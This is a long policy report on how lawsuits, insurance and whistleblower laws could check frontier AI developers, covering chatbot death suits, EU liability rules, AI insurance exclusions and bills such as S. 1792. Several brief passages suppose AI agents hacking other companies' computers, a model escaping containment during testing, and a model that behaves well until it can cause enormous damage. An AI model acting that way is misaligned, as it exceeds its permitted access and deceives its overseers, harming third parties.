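Public Citizen and other nonprofits made the boldest request on 12 November, when they filed a suit in San Francisco to halt development at five leading AI companies. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. That law lets a judge forbid a practice before it causes a disaster. But private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property, which is hard to show in a case about a catastrophe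 that has not happened.

A lawsuit unrelated to injuries has already produced useful evidence. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman over its move away from being a nonprofit. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In early May OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read the jury entries from his private diary, including one that said "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". Florida's lawyers quoted the diary in their complaint less than a month later. It had become public through a wealthy rival's lawsuit, not through a safety regulator, and the entries reveal more about OpenAI's motives than about whether its models are safe.

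### What could stop these cases

Proving causation is the hardest part of many claims. Three suits in a Florida federal court concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A shooter might have found the same facts elsewhere, and a person in despair might have died without ever using a chatbot. Chat logs give victims an unusual advantage because they preserve the conversation. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of a Lebanese boy who died in April could report that two philosophical terms came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Few people injured by a drug or a car have such a full record. Logs help less when the victim of a hack does not know which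 company's model was responsible. Weil concedes that some chains of events are too long for any lawsuit, such as when one developer publishes its methods and a hurried rival causes the harm.

Delay is a serious weakness of liability because models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, while tort cases often take several years and sometimes decades. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the judge who coordinated the San Francisco cases also paused them until they had a trial judge. Florida spent part of the summer arguing over which court should hear its case, until a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

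The threat of a long case can still change a company's behaviour before judgment. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued, although the bad publicity may have mattered as much as the suit. Having several courts also helps, because a delay in one need not hold up the others. While the San Francisco cases were still being organised, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

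Most claims settle, and settlements are often secret. The Garcia settlement ended a promising test case before any jury heard it. Settling may be the best outcome for a grieving family, but it gives other victims no verdict to rely on and insurers little information about what such claims cost. Public officials are less likely to settle in secret because they have to justify the result to voters. Florida law has also prohibited court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard since 1990, but someone has to ask a judge to enforce the ban.

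Arbitration clauses could keep many users out of court. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with American users to a private arbitrator, with no jury and little public record. The clause does not bind state attorneys general, and it should not bind people who never agreed to it, such as the families of murder victims. Children can often cancel contracts they have made. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that Microsoft recently failed to force some ChatGPT users into arbitration, but that case concerned competition, not injury. Arbitration is therefore a bigger obstacle for an adult user with an ordinary complaint than for the people most likely to be harmed in a large accident.

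Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post. It probably does not cover a chatbot's answers, because the company's own model generates them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. The protection might still apply when a chatbot only repeats someone else's text.

The free-speech defence is more dangerous to the plaintiffs. Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* that the wife of a man killed at Florida State University is contesting it. The judge in the Garcia case was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. If the Supreme Court decided that the First Amendment protects such output, the ruling could defeat many of these claims in every state. Claims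 about an AI agent that breaks into a computer would be safer, since hacking is hard to describe as speech.

### Liability in Europe

The European Union has decided by statute that software is a product, a point OpenAI is contesting in San Francisco. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI systems, whether customers download it or use it online. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. These rules address two of the main weaknesses of American litigation,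 the difficulty of proving causation and the developer's control of the evidence.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose servers an AI agent had attacked would have to sue under ordinary national law. Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. The defence could be important for frontier models, which their own developers do not fully understand. Weil's strict liability would have no such exception.

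In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue over a developer's fault. It would have created a presumption that certain failures of care had caused an AI system's harmful output. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned the directive in early 2025. Claims based on fault therefore still fall under member states' differing laws. Most of those countries do not award punitive damages, and the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, so lawyers there have less reason than American ones to risk taking a difficult case against a large developer.

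## The dispute over whether insurers can act as private regulators

The threat of damages several years away may do little to restrain a developer hurrying to release its next model. Insurance can turn that threat into an annual premium, which the insurer can raise as soon as the developer becomes less careful. Scholars disagree about whether insurers would do this for AI.

### How an insurer can make a client safer

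An insurer can set prices and conditions, inspect a client before and during the policy, and refuse to pay a claim if the client dropped a required safeguard. A fire insurer, for example, might give a warehouse owner a discount for installing sprinklers, send an engineer every year to test them, and cancel the policy if they stop working.

But insurance can also make clients careless, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 million and prevents $3 million in expected damages. An uninsured developer should take it. A fully insured one would be spending $1 million to save its insurer $3 million, so it may not bother. If the insurer cuts the premium by $2 million for clients that take the precaution, the developer and the insurer each gain $1 million, but the public is only as safe as it would be without insurance.

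Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses this reasoning to argue that insurance reduces harm overall only if the client was taking too little care to begin with and the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Trout thinks frontier developers take too little care, partly because they are racing for a market in which the winner may take most of the profit. A developer that pays for safety research also cannot keep all the benefit, because rivals can use the results. Young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters, and a bankrupt developer would leave its victims unpaid.

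An insurer that covers several developers has different incentives from any one of them. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) compares it to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses next door, and the insurer benefits when any of them is safer, while the homeowner benefits only from their own. According to the 2025 paper, insurers are likely to do the most good by reducing the risk of catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, because customers already avoid companies whose products hurt them.

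### What insurers did for electricity, factories and reactors

In 1894 fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, then new and dangerous. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that the laboratory earned its reputation while it answered to insurers, who paid when buildings burned. Today manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand a mark they can trust. But a company that an AI agent hacks may never have bought anything from the agent's developer, so it may have had no chance to demand such a mark as a customer.

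Trout's main example from factories is workers' compensation. In the 1910s American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery must explain some of the fall, and Trout does not estimate the insurers' share. The insurers' role also depended on legislators having already made employers liable.

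Nuclear power provides a more direct comparison between insurers and officials. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The latest government report put the figure at one in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant an incident every four years and the government's meant one every 200 years. According to Trout, only the insurers' figure was of the right order of magnitude. This suggests that people with money at stake can avoid an error that officials make. But this is only one comparison, and the insurers worked alongside a government regulator that could inspect the plants.

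Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, and so has a professional interest in the optimistic view. The research was finished before Trout joined, and AIUC did not fund it.

### Weil's proposal for compulsory cover

Weil wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, as nearly every American state requires of car owners. Insurers would then assess developers' safety in place of independent verification organizations, private bodies that developers would typically choose and pay. The government would set minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims. Officials would not have to judge which models are safe, so even a regulator with limited resources might manage both tasks.

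Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company rather than a single model. The insurer would look at how much computing power the developer used in training, how its models performed in safety tests and how widely it deployed them. A new frontier training run or a decision to make a model's weights publicly downloadable would trigger a new assessment. The insurer would charge more when it could not tell how dangerous a model was, which would give the developer a reason to allow closer inspection.

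In Weil's account, competition pushes insurers to price risk accurately, because those that charge too little lose money on claims and those that charge too much lose clients. This is convincing for frequent losses but less so for rare ones. If a disaster has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores it has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years without a claim from it. During that time, its lower premiums can draw clients away from more careful insurers.

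In a 2025 paper, Trout instead proposes that a single specialist insurer cover a few major developers, and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not then shop around for a lenient insurer. But if that insurer made a bad judgement or grew too friendly with its clients, no competitor could correct it.

Both proposals depend on legislators. Weil notes that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and thinks an amendment could add an insurance requirement. Developers with enough influence to weaken a regulator might also persuade Congress to set the minimum coverage very low. If it were $100 million, a company worth hundreds of billions could comply without giving an insurer much reason to inspect it. But once a high minimum was in force, insurers would keep enforcing it even if officials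 lost interest in AI, because the insurers' own money would be at risk.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers, who had two decades to improve their clients' security and mostly did not. One reason was a lack of data. State laws made companies report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many companies kept those quiet to protect their reputations. Insurers built up their own claims records, but attackers then changed tactics. A surge of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

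The records on AI are even thinner. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that use AI barely appear in them, though they make up most of the market for AI insurance. Insurers, like victims, may never learn that AI was involved in a loss.

Cyber insurers could have inspected clients more thoroughly instead of relying on questionnaires and setting premiums by revenue. But clients disliked intrusive assessments and could move to a competitor that asked fewer questions. This is a problem for Weil's argument, because competition led insurers to investigate risk less. Even if cover were compulsory, a developer could still choose the insurer that asked the fewest questions.

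Insurers can also save money by reducing a client's liability without reducing the danger. After a cyberattack, an insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff might use the record in court. The insurer then cannot learn from its own claims which safeguards work. Trout concedes the point and adds that lawyers have kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client. An insurer that behaved this way after an AI accident would weaken the courts as a check, since victims rely on such records to prove their cases.

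Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now continuously scan clients' computers for weaknesses, with help from the cloud companies that host them. Insurers have also agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, in which users prove their identity with something besides a password. Trout thinks AI insurers could do something similar through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to its limits.

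But red-teaming requires access to the model, and an insurer needs the developer's permission to test one that is not yet public. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re's finding that insurers cannot properly evaluate frontier models. Developers restrict access to the most capable models, which score so highly on public tests that the results reveal little. An insurer could make access a condition of cover, but only if the developer needed the cover.

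Trout also argues that crude pricing is better than none. Even if an insurer sets premiums only by a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, a developer that expands will pay more, so the industry has some reason to slow down until it can show that its products are safe. But such premiums don't reward care, because two developers with the same sales would pay the same even if one spent ten times as much on safety. Sales are also a poor measure of danger when a model escapes during testing, before it has earned any money.

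The two sides agree more about policy than about history. Both want laws that make developers report incidents, and Trout adds that such laws make evidence harder to hide. Trout would also make developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, so that insurers would work on preventing harm rather than disputing fault. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that more liability would help if insurers cannot tell which precautions work.

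### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most insurers have responded to AI by preparing to exclude it. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced three exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which businesses buy in case they injure others or damage others' property. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a business's products or completed work.

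The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion for some policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The exclusion removes cover for claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose cover because someone alleged that it had used AI, even if it had not.

By April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurers filed such exclusions for upcoming policies. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By November the exclusions were spreading through general liability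 and professional policies, and most businesses had not checked their cover, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

A policy that does not mention AI may cover it by accident. The business is protected, but the insurer has not charged for the risk and has no reason to inspect it. An AIUC report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies.

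A few specialist insurers come closer to what the optimists describe. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and pays if the tool's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Beazley requires clients to answer questions about how they govern their use of AI. But specialist policies are small. Armilla covers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million.

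These limits could be enough for many businesses, which need insurance partly because developers accept so little liability towards them. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a customer paid $200,000 in that period and the model caused it a $5 million loss, the customer could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The other $4.8 million would fall on the customer's insurer or, if the policy excluded AI, on the customer. Developers promise to defend customers against some intellectual property claims, but not against claims over injuries or cyberattacks.

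### Cover for the developers themselves

Frontier developers need far more cover than any specialist offers. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's settlement of a single copyright case over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, five times that amount. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports only that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it.

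When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI could cause (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also said that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

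Anthropic is rich enough to manage without insurers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand. Insurance cover on the scale of OpenAI's would be about 0.2% of that. An insurer that threatened to cancel such a policy unless Anthropic delayed a model would be unlikely to succeed.

### Whether an insurer that withdraws is still a check

CSIS argues that for many businesses, activities they cannot insure are effectively prohibited. It cites the example of 2012, when the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Iran's exports plummeted because nearly all major ports required ships to prove that they were insured. CSIS describes insurers as the most important regulator of how American businesses use AI, but says they are currently "regulating by withdrawal".

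The sanction worked because the ports demanded proof of insurance. A small software supplier might face similar pressure if a hospital refused to buy from it unless it was insured, and some suppliers may avoid AI for that reason. But nobody with comparable power demands such proof from frontier developers. Customers could put pressure on developers by refusing to use a model they cannot insure, but CSIS notes that even large businesses accept developers' terms because they have few suppliers to choose from.

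An exclusion also applies to careful and careless clients alike. A supplier that tests its chatbot thoroughly loses its cover along with one that does not, and neither can earn a discount or has to satisfy an inspector. CSIS worries mainly that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI. People who think businesses are adopting AI too quickly may welcome that, but exclusions are a poor way to make the remaining uses safer.

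Withdrawal has the advantage of removing moral hazard. An uninsured developer that can pay its own damages bears the whole cost of its carelessness, which is the aim of tort law. For a rich developer and a harm of moderate size, having no insurer may therefore be better than having a lenient one. But the developer still loses a well-informed outsider with a reason to question its decisions, and the advantage disappears when the harm is larger than the developer can pay for.

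Insurers may return to covering AI. Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and low limits, and took about 20 years to become a standard product. An insurance lawyer told Insurance Journal that some companies might charge extra for AI rather than exclude it, partly because broad exclusions could drive clients away. But if AI insurance takes as long to mature as cyber insurance did, it will do little about the models that developers are training now.

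### Why extreme losses escape the premium

An insurer stays solvent by covering many clients who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. Suppose it insures 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, it should expect to pay about $100 million a year, and claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only risk is a 1% chance per year of a defect that costs each of them $10 million. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would owe nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred, which would bankrupt it if it had only $200 million in reserve.

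Insurers are especially wary of AI for this reason. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, whose firm arranged OpenAI's cover, told the *Financial Times* that the industry could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that produced 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS compares the problem to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a single software failure disrupted companies around the world. Insurers of businesses that use AI therefore have good reason to care how safe a few frontier models are, but they have no contract with the developers that would let them inspect the models.

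Even an insurer willing to cover a developer would charge only for what it might have to pay. The table assumes a policy that pays up to $1 billion. The expected harm to society is $10 million a year in every row.

| Size of loss | Chance each year | Expected harm | Expected insurance payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $10 million |
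| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $1 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $10,000 |

A precaution that removed the risk in the last row would save society $10 million a year on average but would justify a premium discount of only about $10,000. Raising the policy limit would help only up to the amount of the insurer's own capital. For larger losses the insurer is judgment-proof too, and Weil accepts that the premium will hardly reflect such risks. Trout is more hopeful and argues that insurers price catastrophes well when they knowingly cover them, and that only prevention can control such losses. The two views are compatible if Trout's argument applies to disasters that would badly hurt an insurer and Weil's to those that would bankrupt it many times over.

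Weil's partial answer for the largest disasters is that an insurer concerned only with ordinary losses might still make them less likely, because better containment during testing and tighter security against theft would reduce the risk of both. But a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would not produce any small claims to alert the insurer.

### Captives, mutuals and government backstops

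A developer that cannot buy enough cover can set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive can set money aside for future claims, but it is not independent, because the developer controls it and bears its losses. Developers could not use a pure captive to meet Trout's proposed insurance mandate. If the captive bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, an outside company would have some money at stake and a reason to question the developer about its risks.

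A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. If frontier developers formed one, each would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want the others to be careful. Trout thinks a mutual would be independent enough to enforce standards because no single member would control its board. American nuclear operators have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a joint company run by insurers covers some of their other risks. A mutual of AI developers might be strict with a reckless member but would have less reason to object to a risk that all its members wanted to take. Its members would also share an interest in weak regulation and low damages.

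Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, if a nuclear accident exceeds the reactor's own insurance, the operators of all licensed reactors must contribute. Weil suggests similar shared liability for AI. If five developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion, victims of any one of them could claim up to $100 billion. Each developer could lose $20 billion through a competitor's mistake, so it would have a strong reason to report a competitor it thought dangerous. But the Act also limits the industry's total liability, and a similar limit for AI would leave developers with little reason to worry about damage above it.

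CSIS objects that nuclear reactors are few, in known locations and regulated by one federal agency, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. An accident might affect thousands of them without anyone being sure which model caused it. The objection is weaker for a scheme that covers only developers, since there are few of them, but officials would still have to decide whose model caused the harm.

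Governments can also act as a backstop, paying the part of a loss that private insurers cannot. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of extreme attacks. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI.

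A government backstop would keep private insurers in the market, where they could inspect developers and set conditions. But they would have less reason to do either for losses that taxpayers would bear. They would also depend on the government to maintain the scheme, and a government that wanted rapid AI development could use that dependence to discourage strict conditions. China's government already treats insurance as a way to speed up AI adoption. It issued guidelines for this in March 2026, and a state-controlled insurer sells cover for generative AI. Such an insurer is unlikely to restrain a developer that the government wants to succeed.

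Even a government backstop can be too small for an extreme loss. The American terrorism insurance scheme caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, while COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments of such extreme risks, hold them liable for false assessments, and keep public oversight of any risk that premiums do not reflect, so regulators would still have to oversee the worst dangers.

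## The case for protecting employees who speak out

Employees can know of a danger before it leads to a lawsuit or an insurance claim. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) argue in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that as federal oversight shrinks, insiders may be the only people left who can expose AI's risks to the public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that many of the worst risks could emerge while a developer is still using a model internally. If the developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run, the people who know are its employees.

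Not every other check on AI developers depends on employees who speak out. Lawsuits have revealed chat logs and an OpenAI executive's diary without a whistleblower's help, but only after somebody had a reason to sue. Until then, regulators, insurers and reporters mostly know what a developer chooses to tell them, unless an employee tells them more.

### How a disclosure travels

The Transformer article, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise a problem informally first, often more than once, then try the company's official channel, and approach legislators or the press only when that fails.

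Internal reporting channels can do some good. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than 1.2 million internal reports from American public companies. Companies whose staff used these channels one standard deviation more than average had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid about 20% less to settle them. Well-run companies may have both busier channels and fewer lawsuits, so the channels may not be the cause. At OpenAI, reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any claim that resulted. Transformer calls this a major conflict of interest. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

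Employees usually turn to a regulator next. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer complained to the company's board and to the Federal Trade Commission that its image generator was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. Cortese and colleagues report that Microsoft allegedly kept selling the product without significant changes. Most American states protect an employee who makes such a complaint only if it concerns a violation of law. New York also protects reports of serious dangers to the public, so an engineer there may have more protection than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

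An employee can also go to a legislator, who can hold hearings and demand documents but cannot order a company to fix a model. Going to the press is the riskiest step because American law gives private-sector employees who do so almost no protection, but publicity may finally make the company act.

A captured regulator can stop an employee's report from going further by ignoring it, so it helps if the employee can choose among several recipients. The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would protect reports to the Attorney General, to regulators and police, and to any member of Congress. A company would struggle to influence all 535 members, but any member who receives a report can still choose not to act on it.

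Protection can also fail at the agency that enforces it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees who reported fraud at public companies, and put the Labor Department in charge of their complaints. The department read the law so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recounts this episode, which Congress corrected in 2010. S. 1792 also sends complaints to the Labor Department, but lets the employee take the case to a federal court and a jury if there is no final decision within 180 days, so the department could not block a complaint by stalling. If it rejected the complaint before then, however, the employee could only appeal, and judges would review the department's decision instead of hearing the case afresh.

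### OpenAI's agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. After the news site Vox reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, and it released most of those employees from the agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes the reversal to media coverage and notes that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. A researcher who could not afford to lose the shares, or who had no reporter interested in the story, might have signed.

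In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism of risks and to set up an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If that failed, they wanted to be free to go public.

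That July, insiders raised concerns that OpenAI's contracts seemed to make employees ask permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such contact, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October. A published policy helps employees who don't know where to report a concern, but a company can change it at any time.

### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon quit as a researcher at Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Their ideas included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems and a pause in development,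 and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee.

The leaders who controlled the timetable were less moved. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend them on a narrow bill about data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Lawmakers made proposals, negotiated in the Senate and formed a caucus after the elections, but they passed no law.

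New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited Coxon and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a hearing on 5 October. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), three of the companies agreed to attend only after Menin's office warned them of subpoenas. The council was considering bills that would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances and require outside checks before some systems could operate in the city. A city council cannot regulate the whole industry, but it could call executives to a public hearing while Congress was out of session.

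Coxon's post warned of danger and revealed what researchers believe, but it disclosed no document, failed test or hidden incident. Anyone could understand it, and Coxon could write it without revealing a trade secret. But an official could not investigate it, and a victim's lawyer could not use it to prove that Anthropic had been careless. His colleagues' agreement confirmed that the belief was sincere and fairly common, but not that it was correct. By contrast, *The New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings disclosed facts, and investigators could find out who received the warnings and what they did next.

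Whistleblower statutes generally protect people who report a specific violation or danger to a particular official. A general warning of extinction might not qualify, even if the employee sent it to a senator, and a post on X would have almost no protection. A researcher with a vague but frightening worry may therefore have to resign to voice it safely, and would then no longer see what happens inside the company.

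### What the laws and bills would protect

Developers have fought whistleblower protection less than most other rules. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* observed that SB 53 won approval from prominent opponents of SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed. This may be partly because SB 53 protects fewer people. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer outside that group who discovers a danger has to rely on older laws. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

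SB 53 also requires the danger to be severe. Unless the developer has broken SB 53, the employee must reasonably believe that the developer's activities create a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who thought a model might cause ten deaths would not meet this threshold.

The European Union's general Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would probably bring retaliation or no result. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a secure online tool for reports about AI.

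In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced S. 1792 in May 2025. In July 2026 it was still in committee, and *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a page on the bill tracker PolicySoup, showed no recorded activity. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. If S. 1792 does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

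The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, contains a second set of protections. It defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law, but it also refers to the statute that protects government employees who report dangers to the public. Courts would have to decide whether that reference gives an engineer at a private company the same protection. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws specifically about developing AI models, which might remove some of SB 53's protections.

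The sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for leaving out the whistleblower protections entirely, even though it created a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. An employee could have used the channel, but the bill would not have stopped the company from firing them for it. By early December, Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two stronger bills before it, none of which would override stricter state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

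| Law or bill | Who gets protection | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedies for retaliation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Managers, colleagues able to act, state Attorney General, federal authorities | Court orders, legal fees | None |
| EU directive and AI Act (in force) | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company, authorities and, on some conditions, the public | Vary by country; the employer must prove it had another reason | None |
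| S. 1792 (in committee in July 2026) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failures to respond to specific dangers; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Managers, colleagues able to act, regulators, police, Attorney General, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | None |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Same as S. 1792 | Violations of federal law involving AI; possibly dangers to the public | Same as S. 1792 | Same as S. 1792 | None |
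| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Nobody | Safety incidents | A federal reporting channel | None | None |

### Gaps in the Senate bill

According to LawAI, the most important feature of S. 1792 is that it would protect people who report dangers to public safety. Sayidali and colleagues give the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned a government body.

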